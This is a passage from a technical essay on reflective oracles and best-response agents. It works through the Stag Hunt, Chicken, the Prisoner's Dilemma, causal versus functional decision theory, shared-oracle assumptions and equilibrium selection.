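The difference between programs also matters within a single game. Suppose player 1 asks about E₁, which models player 2 as an agent that asks about E₂, but player 2 actually asks about the padded machine E₂*, which models player 1 as an agent that asks about E₁*. Under the oracle just described, player 1 hunts stag, player 2 hunts hare, and player 1 gets nothing. Both players know the payoffs and how the other reasons, but each is wrong about the text of the other's program. Theorem 4.1 does not apply, because it assumes that each player's model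 of the world contains the programs the others actually run. Fallenstein's post states the result with a similar condition, that the agents have enough common knowledge.

### Players that ask the identical question

The general construction numbers the players, so E₁ and E₂ are usually different programs. But in a symmetric game, where both players have the same actions and payoffs, they can use one comparison machine E that models the opponent as another agent asking about E. Both players then submit the same query, (E, 1/2). The oracle has only one reply probability for that query, so both players must use the same strategy, even though their replies are drawn independently.

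In Chicken this rules out the efficient equilibria. With the payoffs divided by 3, swerving is worth 2/3, and going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 if not. Action 1 is swerving, and x is the probability that the oracle replies 1. Going straight has expected utility x, and E returns 1 with probability (2/3 − x + 1)/2.

- If x is below 2/3, this is above 1/2, so the oracle must reply 1 with certainty. But then x = 1.
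- If x is above 2/3, it is below 1/2, so the oracle must reply 0 with certainty. But then x = 0.
- If x equals 2/3, there is a tie, and 2/3 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore makes these drivers play the mixed equilibrium, in which they sometimes crash. The two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight would require the oracle to answer the same query with different probabilities. If one driver's comparison machine had an extra line that did nothing, and both drivers' models accounted for it, the queries would differ. The oracle could then answer 1 for one driver and 0 for the other, but it could also still answer 1 with probability 2/3 for both.

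In the Stag Hunt, the identical query does not rule out any of the three equilibria, because the hunters use the same strategy in each. Players who make identical queries always have an equilibrium to play in a finite symmetric game, because Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries.

### From equilibria back to oracles

Theorem 5.1 conversely obtains oracles from equilibria. It applies to a finite set R of n queries that is closed, meaning that machines in the set ask only about queries in the set, and bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than some number B of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, in which every Nash equilibrium gives reply probabilities that are reflective on R.

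Each query (M, p) has a main player, whose probability of taking action 1 is the oracle's probability of replying 1. Action 0 gives this player a payoff of p, and action 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that M returns 1. The main player therefore takes action 1 with certainty if that probability is above p, takes action 0 with certainty if it is below p, and may mix if the two are equal, as the reflection conditions require.

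To set the payoff for action 1, the game has to reproduce M's calls to the oracle, which it can't do with the main players' actions alone. For example, the liar that asks about itself twice returns 1 only if both replies are 0, so it returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². If one player's single action stood for both replies, the replies would always agree and the probability would be 1 − x. Each main player therefore has B copy players, who use the same probability as the main player but randomise independently. When a machine asks about itself, the copies also keep the main player's payoff for action 1 from depending on that player's own action.

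Copy players have no reason of their own to imitate anyone, so each one plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player. Let the main player take action 1 with probability q and the copy with probability c. The copy earns 1 by matching the auxiliary player's action. The auxiliary player earns 1 in two situations:

- by taking action 0 when the copy takes action 1 and the main player takes action 0;
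- by taking action 1 when the copy takes action 0 and the main player takes action 1.

Action 0 is therefore worth c(1 − q) to the auxiliary player and action 1 is worth q(1 − c), a difference of c − q. If c were above q, the auxiliary player would take action 0 and the copy would match it, making c = 0, which is not above q. If c were below q, both would take action 1, making c = 1, which is not below q. So c must equal q in equilibrium.

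A liar machine that makes one call needs three players, and the liar that makes two calls needs five. The two Stag Hunt agents need ten, because each comparison machine makes two calls, running the other agent once for each of its own two actions.

Here, unlike in the general existence proof, any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will produce correct replies for R. The constructed game has an equilibrium for every consistent set of replies, including all three in the Stag Hunt, so the replies depend on which equilibrium the algorithm finds.

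## Why do these agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma?

A best-response agent compares its two actions while holding the other player's behaviour fixed. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives it a lower payoff whatever the other player does, so it defects under every reflective oracle.

### The calculation

To bring the payoffs into the range from 0 to 1, add 1 to each and divide by 3. A player now gets 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. (Before the division these are 2, 1, 3 and 0, the same payoffs as in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an online tutorial.)

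Let action 1 be cooperating. Player 1's comparison machine E₁ runs two versions of the world, W₁(1) = F(1, A₂) and W₁(0) = F(0, A₂). The substitution overwrites player 1's own action and nothing else. In both versions player 2 is the unaltered program A₂, which makes its usual oracle call and cooperates with some probability q. Player 1's expected utilities are therefore

- 2q/3 for cooperating;
- 2q/3 + 1/3 for defecting.

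Cooperating costs 1/3 whatever q is, so E₁ returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3.

This holds on average, though not in every run. E₁ runs A₂ twice, and the two oracle calls are independent. If q is 1/2, then in a quarter of runs player 2 cooperates only in the version where player 1 cooperates, and E₁ returns 1 with probability 2/3. In another quarter, player 2 cooperates only in the version where player 1 defects, and the probability is 0. In the remaining half it is 1/3, and the average over all runs is also 1/3.

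Since 1/3 is below 1/2, a reflective oracle must reply 0 to (E₁, 1/2) with certainty, and the same goes for player 2. In the Stag Hunt, the machine's probability crossed 1/2 as the other hunter's strategy changed, which allowed three equilibria. Here it never reaches 1/2, so the oracle has no tie to break and only one set of replies is consistent. Useless lines in the program make no difference, because the calculation is the same for every version. An oracle that made the agents cooperate even occasionally would give false replies about E₁, so it would not be reflective.

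These agents defect even when defecting gains them little. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) uses a version in which each player can take $1,000 or leave it, and leaving it gives the other player $1,000,000. Dividing the payoffs by the highest possible one, $1,001,000, makes the loss from cooperating 1/1001. The comparison machine then returns 1 with probability 500/1001, or about 0.4995, which is still below 1/2, so the oracle must return 0 with certainty.

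The substitution has the same effect when player 2 tries to predict player 1. Suppose player 2 is the program O(A₁, 1/2), which cooperates if the oracle replies that A₁ is more likely than not to cooperate. W₁(1) replaces player 1's action with cooperation, but player 2's query is still about the program A₁, so the reply is the same as in W₁(0). Player 1 therefore defects, and player 2 correctly predicts this and defects too, although the same prediction is wrong in the hypothetical world where player 1 cooperates.

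### Playing against an exact copy

Suppose both players use the same comparison machine E, so they submit the same query and must cooperate with the same probability x. With the original payoffs, each player's expected payoff is 2x − x = x, so both would do best with x = 1.

The comparison machine changes only player 1's action and runs the other copy unchanged, with q = x in both versions of the world. Cooperating still lowers player 1's payoff by 1/3, E still returns 1 with probability 1/3, and the only consistent value is x = 0. In Chicken, the same query ruled out two of the three equilibria, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, which is already symmetric.

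In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as if its decisions also controlled an identical robot. They say the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". For a best-response agent, the program W_A sets that boundary. Fallenstein and colleagues assume W_A is given and require it to reproduce the actual world when given the action the agent actually takes.

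Changing W_A can make the agents cooperate. Suppose they are exact copies and the hypothetical world overwrites both outputs, so that W′(a) = F(a, a). Cooperating then has utility 2/3 and defecting 1/3. The new comparison machine returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, so every reflective oracle must reply 1 and both copies cooperate. Because the reply is certain, the copies always act alike, and W′ reproduces the actual world as required. The oracle's conditions are unchanged, but an agent that uses W′ no longer follows causal decision theory, because one copy's output does not cause the other's.

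In a 2014 reply to a reader, Fallenstein said that the agents will defect in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma because they play Nash equilibria, and added that she was not advocating this as a desirable feature. Philosophers had already been arguing for decades over whether defecting against a copy is a mistake.

### The causal case for defecting

Lewis thinks it rational to defect however alike the two players are, and however certain they may be that they will decide alike. Whether I get my million depends on whether the other player leaves the $1,000, and my choice has no causal effect on that. Defecting, which here means taking the $1,000, therefore leaves me $1,000 better off than I would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the principle behind this argument: a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not just evidence of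 one.

Lewis's main claim is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a form of Newcomb's Problem. In Newcomb's Problem, an agent can take a visible $1,000 in addition to a closed box, which contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000. One way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch. The other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is such a replica, though perhaps not a good one. Lewis argues that anyone who would take the $1,000 in one problem should take it in the other.

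The dispute can arise even if the replica is not very reliable. Let r be the $1,000 divided by the $1,000,000, and let the replica's reliability be the agent's average confidence that the two will choose alike, given each of the agent's two choices. Lewis calculates that an agent who treats their choice as evidence about the other player's will decline the $1,000 if the reliability is above (1 + r)/2, or 0.5005 here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2, so r is 1/2 and the reliability must be above 3/4 for such an agent to cooperate. Below that, Lewis says, defecting is rational on either view.

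The obvious objection is that copies who reason causally do worse than copies who don't. Causal decision theorists answer this objection in Newcomb's Problem by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that rational agents are not at fault for being punished for how they are disposed to choose. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) attribute this answer to the philosopher James Joyce and reply that the predictor responds only to the predicted action, not to how the agent arrives at it, so any agent can get the larger prize by predictably leaving the $1,000.

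### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He recounts in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) that he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice counting against all nineteen others. In each pairing, both players got $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

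Hofstadter argued that if reason alone dictates an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So the rational players either all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers the $57 they get if all cooperate. This would hold even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A player who changed their mind would change only their belief about what is in the envelopes, not the contents. Hofstadter calls reasoners superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on, and take all of it into account.

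He also considers randomising. If two players both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest at p = 1. A best-response agent with the same payoffs instead treats the other player's probability p as fixed and compares its own two actions. Defecting gains $1 if the other player defects and $2 if the other cooperates, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability (4 − p)/10. This is at most 0.4, so the agent defects.

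Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which paid the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. One of them, Scott Buresh, reasoned much as a best-response agent does. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time and assumed he was typical, so he expected about a third of the others to cooperate. He then calculated his best reply and defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind to simulate the others but ignored that they would do the same final calculation. Hofstadter agrees that anyone who regards their decision as independent of the others' should defect.

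The experiment's result does not count against superrationality, because Hofstadter's argument applies only to people who all reason in the same way and rely on each other to do so, and his friends plainly did not. But the argument shows only that ideal reasoners will all choose alike. Lewis grants this, and would defect even if he were certain of it. Best-response agents that share a program also choose alike, and they defect. To reach cooperation, Hofstadter must also assume that a reasoner should compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing.

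### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply that step with a general rule. In their functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They list several forerunners, including the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against her psychological twin, with the same payoffs as in Lewis's version. The twins decide in separate rooms, and both know that they reason the same way. A causal agent reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and gains $1,000 by defecting, so both twins defect and get $1,000 each. A functional agent treats the outcome of her reasoning as the outcome of her twin's as well. Both get $1,000,000 if that outcome is to cooperate and $1,000 if it is to defect, so she cooperates.

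Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal agents go wrong because they imagine impossible situations. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both show 7336, and it makes no sense to ask what one would show if the other showed something else while both were working. A causal agent imagines the same kind of impossibility when she considers defecting while her perfect twin cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the link between the twins' decisions from statistical correlation. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking has no effect on either. The lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision, so a functional agent, like a causal agent, holds it fixed when she imagines smoking.

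The programs A₁ and O(A₁, 1/2) from the calculation above fit this diagnosis, because player 2 reliably predicts player 1 in the actual world but not in the hypothetical world where player 1 cooperates. For exact copies, the modified program W′(a) = F(a, a) avoids this problem by treating the action a as the output of the shared program everywhere it runs.

It is harder to say what should happen when the two programs are not identical. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), functional agents cooperate with their twins and defect against causal agents. The paper also covers agents whose decisions are only partly correlated. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability 0.8, whichever choice the agent makes. With payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, cooperating is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent should cooperate,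 which agrees with the threshold of 3/4 from Lewis's formula. But the calculation takes the 0.8 as given, and the theory has to explain which correlations should persist when the agent imagines choosing differently.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the difficulty precise with diagrams that include variables for each agent's decision rule and action. Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule. In a diagram of physical causes, this has no effect on the twin, because the twin's rule is not a physical effect of the agent's. Choosing a policy instead of a single act is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. The diagram also needs an arrow for the logical connection between the rules, and deciding where such arrows belong would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

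A copy of E with one useless line added is a different machine, and the conditions on a reflective oracle do not determine whether a hypothetical change to one machine should carry over to the other. Whoever writes W_A has to decide that. Both sides of the dispute agree on what two causal copies and two functional copies will earn, but they disagree about which hypothetical worlds a rational agent should compare. Fallenstein and colleagues settle this in advance by building causal agents.

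### Self-ratification

A causal agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the other player and still defect. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their agents with a version of causal decision theory that takes this evidence into account. Joyce and the philosopher Allan Gibbard use that version to justify mixed Nash equilibria. An action self-ratifies if it still has the highest causal expected utility after the agent updates on the evidence that it is taking that action. A precursor of this idea is Richard Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability, which Skyrms (1990) describes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions.

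In Matching Pennies between players who predict each other accurately, heads does not self-ratify for the matching player, because learning that they will play heads tells them that the opponent will play tails, which makes tails the better choice. Tails fails in the same way, but tossing a fair coin self-ratifies. *Comments on McClennen*, a paper from the early 1990s, points out that, strangely, either move is rational by expected utility alone, and so is any other lottery between them, yet the theory selects one particular lottery.

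Against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defecting self-ratifies. The agent infers its copy's action from its own choice, but then holds that action fixed when it compares alternatives. If it learns that it will cooperate, it concludes that its copy will too, and defecting would then give it 1 instead of 2/3. If it learns that it will defect, it expects its copy to defect, and cooperating would then give it 0 instead of 1/3.

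Fallenstein and colleagues say that reflection places similar constraints on the players' mixed strategies as a whole. The constraint applies to the oracle's table of replies, which must remain correct given how the agents use it. The agents do not update on their own choices.

The Death in Damascus problem shows how close the two ideas are. Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a ratification procedure that Joyce endorses leaves a causal agent with a 50.05% probability of staying. Now let a best-response agent and Death both act on the same oracle query, so that each is in Damascus with probability x. Staying is worth 1,000,000(1 − x) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000x − 1,000. If staying were better, the oracle would have to make x equal to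 1, but then staying would be worse. Similarly, if fleeing were better, x would have to be 0, but then fleeing would be worse. The two options must therefore be worth the same, which gives x = 0.5005.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the causal agent acts as if it had about an even chance of surviving, although Death's prediction is perfect. With the oracle, the agent really does have that chance, because it and Death make separate calls to the oracle and get independent replies, so its beliefs are accurate. Its belief about the copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also accurate, since it expects the copy to defect and the copy does.

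### Repeating the game

In an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, and the choice of oracle matters again. Hofstadter stresses that his letter described a single round, in which nobody could learn from or respond to anyone else's behaviour. Robert Axelrod, whose work showed that cooperative strategies do well in the repeated game, was among the friends who defected. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas*, draws the same contrast for Newcomb's Problem, recommending both boxes if it occurs once but only one box if it recurs indefinitely.

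Suppose the players see each other's past actions, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Permanent defection is an equilibrium for every δ. If the other player will defect in every round regardless, cooperating in any round lowers a player's payoff in that round by 1 and gains nothing later.

Now let both players follow a plan of permanent retaliation: cooperate until someone defects, and from then on always defect. If neither departs from it, each gets 1 in every round, worth

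1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 2 in that round. The other player defects in every later round, so the defector can then do no better than defect too and get 0. Keeping to the plan is therefore at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2. Waiting before defecting does not change the comparison, because the remaining rounds always look the same.

To see the oracle's part in this, suppose each player chooses once, at the outset, between permanent retaliation (action 1) and permanent defection (action 0). This is an ordinary single-move game, so the theorem that best-response agents play a Nash equilibrium applies. Take δ = 3/4 and multiply all totals by 1 − δ to express them as averages per round. Two retaliators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator gets −1/4 from the first round and the defector gets 1/2.

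Adding 1/4 and dividing by 5/4 brings these payoffs into the range from 0 to 1. If the other player chooses retaliation with probability q, retaliation has expected utility q and defection has (1 + 2q)/5. The comparison machine returns 1 with probability (4 + 3q)/10, and there are three consistent possibilities:

| Probability that each player chooses retaliation | Probability that each comparison machine returns 1 | Reply that reflection requires |
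|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 with certainty |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | any |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 with certainty |

Some reflective oracles therefore make these agents cooperate in every round, and others make them always defect, even if the agents are exact copies of each other. For other discount factors δ, the two plans are equally good when the other player chooses retaliation with probability (1 − δ)/δ. This probability is 1 at δ = 1/2 and would have to exceed 1 for any smaller δ, so below 1/2 defection is always the better plan and every reflective oracle must reply 0.

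## Must all the agents share one oracle, and where would it come from?

Best-response agents are guaranteed to play a Nash equilibrium only if they consult the same oracle, or oracles that agree on the queries that matter in their game. A reflective oracle answers queries about machines that run with that oracle. If player 2 consults a different one, player 1's oracle can satisfy the definition and still lead player 1 to a wrong prediction about player 2.

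### Two hunters with different oracles

When the two hunters in the Stag Hunt share an oracle, its reply probability for player 2's query determines how likely player 2 is to hunt stag. The same probability enters player 1's calculation, because player 1's comparison machine E₁ runs player 2's program, which makes that query. The same holds with the players swapped, so each has the right probabilities for the other's actions. Classical game theory leaves this coordination unexplained, but here it comes from the shared oracle's replies.

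Suppose player 1 consults an oracle S, under which both hunters hunt stag, and player 2 consults an oracle H, under which both hunt hare. Both oracles are reflective. With S, player 1's comparison machine simulates a partner who also uses S and hunts stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4 and hunting hare 3, so S returns 1 and player 1 hunts stag. With H, player 2's machine simulates a partner who hunts hare, so hunting stag would earn 0 and player 2 hunts hare. Player 1 therefore hunts stag alone and gets 0, while player 2 gets 3.

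Neither oracle has given a false reply. E₁, run with S, does return 1 with probability 5/8. But the real player 2 runs with H, so each player has chosen the best response to a partner who shares its oracle, which its real partner does not. The result is not an equilibrium, because either player could have gained by switching alone. Player 1 would have got 3 by hunting hare, and player 2 would have got 4 by hunting stag. Player 2 cannot detect the mistake from its payoff, since it expected 3 and got 3.

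A mismatch does not always hurt the players. In Chicken, suppose the drivers make different queries, so an oracle can answer them differently. If each driver's oracle predicts that this driver will go straight and the other will swerve, they crash and get 0 each. If each driver's oracle predicts that this driver will swerve and the other will go straight, both swerve and get 2 each. This is the same as in the mixed equilibrium, though either could have got 3 by going straight. In Matching Pennies and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch makes no difference because every reflective oracle gives the same answers to the players' queries.

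Doubt about whether the oracle is shared can rule out the stag equilibrium. Suppose each hunter believes that with probability h the other uses an oracle like H and will hunt hare, and that with probability 1 − h they share an oracle. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe can hold such beliefs because their world program can draw a hypothesis at random. If a partner with the same oracle hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4(1 − h)q on average. When h is above 1/4, this is less than 3, the value of hunting hare, even if q = 1, so every reflective oracle must make both players hunt hare.

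Each player could have a separate oracle that also answers questions about the others. Wyeth and colleagues consider this for players who have different sets of actions, and point out that the oracles would have to answer queries about each other consistently. They instead use a single oracle that keeps track of which action set each answer refers to. Separate oracles that met the consistency requirement would lead to equilibrium play, but the players would still depend on something in common, because the oracles' answers would have to fit together.

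### Where a shared oracle could come from

The shared oracle is an assumption, and in a game with several equilibria it coordinates the agents on one of them. Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute described the 2016 work by Leike and colleagues as making it possible to model agents that reach Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". This is true only of the agents' choices, since each agent works out a best response without being told to play an equilibrium.

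Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and write that "it is hard to see how" one could justify it. They give an example of a player with good reason to depart from equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who has seen an opponent usually choose rock in earlier games might well choose paper instead of randomising.

Learning from experience does not obviously remove the need for a common oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who learn about each other in a repeated game come close to equilibrium play, but all of their players compute strategies with the same oracle. A player's initial beliefs can cover every opponent whose choice probabilities an ordinary program can compute to any requested precision, whichever oracle the player uses. But the proof does not guarantee that those beliefs cover an opponent who computes best responses with a different oracle.

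One way to justify sharing an oracle is to make it part of physics. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a program with access to the agent's oracle can compute the laws of the agent's world. They suggest imagining the agent inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules, and letting those rules refer to the oracle. All agents in such a world have the same oracle because they live under the same laws. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly has agents predict their universe by querying an oracle that the universe's program can also query, and it proves that a suitable oracle exists.

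On this reading, whether two hunters go after stag or hare depends on a law of nature. The reading also requires unusual physics. Leike and colleagues note that reflective oracles are not computable, so a world that an ordinary program can simulate does not contain one, and its agents could at best approximate one.

Wyeth and colleagues offer a more modest interpretation based on limited computing power. People should model each other as having roughly comparable abilities, and since those abilities are finite, their reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. This explains why there might be something like an oracle, but two people's reasoning could still stop in different ways.

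They find a shared oracle easier to defend when there is only one agent, because an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions can sensibly use one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. They apply this to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. They expect their convergence results to hold even if the surroundings never consult an oracle, provided that some program with the agent's oracle would behave the same way. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or subagents within one mind, since these are at least partly cooperative and have a common source for their expectations.

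### How an approximating algorithm selects an equilibrium

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program's guesses can converge on their reply probabilities. Two agents could therefore try to share an oracle by running the same program. Leike and colleagues construct one that works as follows:

1. List all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, write a provisional table for the first k queries, using only reply probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
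3. Test the table by running the machines in those queries for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. Cut off any run that asks about a query further down the list, and allow a margin for the table's rounding. The results give lower limits on how often each machine returns 1 and how often it returns 0. Reject the table if these limits already show that one of its replies is wrong.
4. If the table passes, go on to stage k + 1, add the next query and change each old entry by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no such extension passes, go back and try another table.

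There are only finitely many tables at each stage, so the program can return to a given stage only finitely often. It never runs out of tables altogether, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its entries gives a table that passes at every stage. The program therefore eventually settles on a sequence of tables that converges to a reflective oracle.

The proof works for any order of queries that a program can generate. It doesn't specify which table to pick when several pass the test, or which single-entry table to start from. (Leike and colleagues count two possible starting tables, as do Wyeth and colleagues, but their definition allows three, with entries 0, 1/2 and 1.) The later version by Wyeth and colleagues adds tests to ensure that the oracle has a single cut-off for each machine, but it also leaves these choices open.

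In the Stag Hunt, these choices can decide what the players do. Suppose both hunters use the same comparison machine E, and the program always tries the smallest entries first. The entry for the first query on the list then starts at 0 and can later rise by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. If that query is (E, 1/2), the consistent reply probabilities are 0, 3/4 and 1. The entry can reach only 0, so both players hunt hare. The program never has to discard its starting entry, because some reflective oracle has that entry.

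Now let N be a machine that runs E and returns the opposite result, and put the query (N, 7/16) first instead.

| What the hunters do | Probability that E returns 1 | Probability that N returns 1 | Required reply to (N, 7/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Each hunts stag with probability 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both hunt stag | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |

The entry again starts at 0 and cannot rise above 1/2, so the reply must be 0, and both players hunt stag. The new order raises each player's payoff from 3 to 4, although the game, the agents and the rule of trying small entries first are unchanged.

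Ties leave the program even more freedom. In the earlier game where player 1 gets nothing either way and player 2 gets a dollar if player 1 takes action 1, every reply to player 1's query is correct. If that query is first on the list, the program could start its entry at 0 or at 1, and the payoffs provide no basis for either choice. Player 2's expected payoff is at most 50 cents if the entry starts at 0 and at least 50 cents if it starts at 1.

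Running the same program also doesn't guarantee that two agents share an oracle. Leike and colleagues describe the program as an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to get a preliminary answer. If player 1 stops early, it may act on a table that player 2's longer run has rejected, and then the two are again using different replies. They can avoid this by agreeing on when to stop, but the table they share might still be wrong.

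### Is it easier to agree on an algorithm?

If players agree on an algorithm that approximates an oracle, that one agreement covers every game. Otherwise they would need to settle on an equilibrium each time they met a new game, including games that nobody had foreseen. The oracle's table is infinite, so players could not write it down, but the algorithm could be a short program.

They could also agree before they knew their roles. Each driver in Chicken prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. But if both are equally likely to be the one who swerves, either of these equilibria gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Both would therefore do well to accept an algorithm that picks either one.

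However, choosing an algorithm can be the same problem as choosing an equilibrium. Suppose each hunter must choose one of the two lists above without knowing the other's choice. The list that starts with (E, 1/2) makes its user hunt hare, and the one that starts with (N, 7/16) makes its user hunt stag. If both choose the stag list, they get 4 each. If only one does, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. These are the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, so the hunters have as much reason to hesitate over the lists as over the hunt. If they could make a binding agreement about the lists, they could make one to hunt stag instead.

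Agreeing on an algorithm also involves more details than choosing one of the Stag Hunt's three equilibria. The players need the same programming language, the same order of queries, the same order for trying tables and a compatible time to stop. They must also describe the game with exactly the same program text.

Players can also find it hard to see what they are agreeing to. The two lists were easy to analyse because the decisive query came first. If it comes millions of places down the list, the reply may depend on many earlier entries, which the program may revise after any number of steps. This uncertainty may make agreement easier, since nobody knows whom the algorithm will favour, but players may also commit themselves to hunting hare in a game where they could have had the stag.

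For a single game that the players already know, then, agreeing on an algorithm is no easier than agreeing on an equilibrium. An algorithm is more useful when the players expect many unfamiliar games and have had an earlier chance to adopt a common standard. Programs written by one designer and subagents of a single mind have had that chance, but two strangers who meet for one hunt have not.

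## Do game theory's own selection rules single out an oracle?

Players who have not agreed on an algorithm might still reach the same equilibrium by following the same selection principle. Game theorists have proposed several such principles, but some leave a continuum of reflective oracles to choose from, and others require conditions that no reflective oracle can meet in every game.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, distinguish equilibrium refinement, which discards unreasonable equilibria however many remain, from equilibrium selection, which narrows the prediction to a single equilibrium.

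### Adding noise to the replies

In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection, a refinement based on the idea that an equilibrium should survive if players occasionally make mistakes. In a perturbed game, each player has to play every action with at least some small positive probability. A Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

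For oracles, we add the noise to the calls, so that in every program a call returns the oracle's reply with probability 1 − ε and the result of a fair coin toss with probability ε. For each ε, some oracle is reflective for these noisy programs, and a trembling-hand reflective oracle is a limit of such oracles as ε goes to zero. At least one such limit exists because the tables of replies form a compact set, and the closed-graph condition from the existence proof ensures that the limit is reflective for the original programs.

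The noise removes equilibria that rely on weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if another action is never worse and sometimes better. In the small ultimatum game over $10, rejecting the unequal offer is weakly dominated, because it costs the responder $2 if the proposer tries to keep $8 and nothing otherwise. Without noise, some reflective oracles still make the responder reject the unequal offer, so the proposer offers an even split.

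With noise, the proposer makes the unequal offer with probability at least ε/2. A policy of rejecting it therefore costs the responder at least ε dollars on average, so the oracle's answer must make the responder choose to accept. The responder then rejects only by mistake, with probability ε/2, and the unequal offer is worth 8 − 4ε dollars on average to the proposer. For small ε this is more than the $5 from an equal split, so every trembling-hand reflective oracle gives the proposer $8.

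In the Stag Hunt, the noise eliminates none of the equilibria. If the oracle replies 1 (stag) to both hunters, each hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2. This is above 3/4 when ε is below 1/2, so 1 is still the correct reply. If the oracle replies 0 to both, each hunts stag with probability ε/2, and 0 is still correct. The mixed equilibrium also remains, with a reply probability of (3/4 − ε/2)/(1 − ε), which tends to 3/4 as ε tends to 0. Both pure equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out that strict equilibria pass every test of this kind proposed by then.

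Noise also leaves a continuum of oracles. The noisy version of M = O(M, 1/2) returns 1 with probability (1 − ε)x + ε/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when x is. So x can still be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the oracle can still encode any binary sequence in its replies about the copies of M.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Selten and John Harsanyi went further in a 1988 book, which sets out a theory meant to select exactly one equilibrium in every game. Two of the theory's criteria compare equilibria directly.

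One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt, the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium because it pays each hunter 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by what each player loses by deviating alone. In a two-player game with two actions each and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses risk-dominates the other. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare risk-dominates stag.

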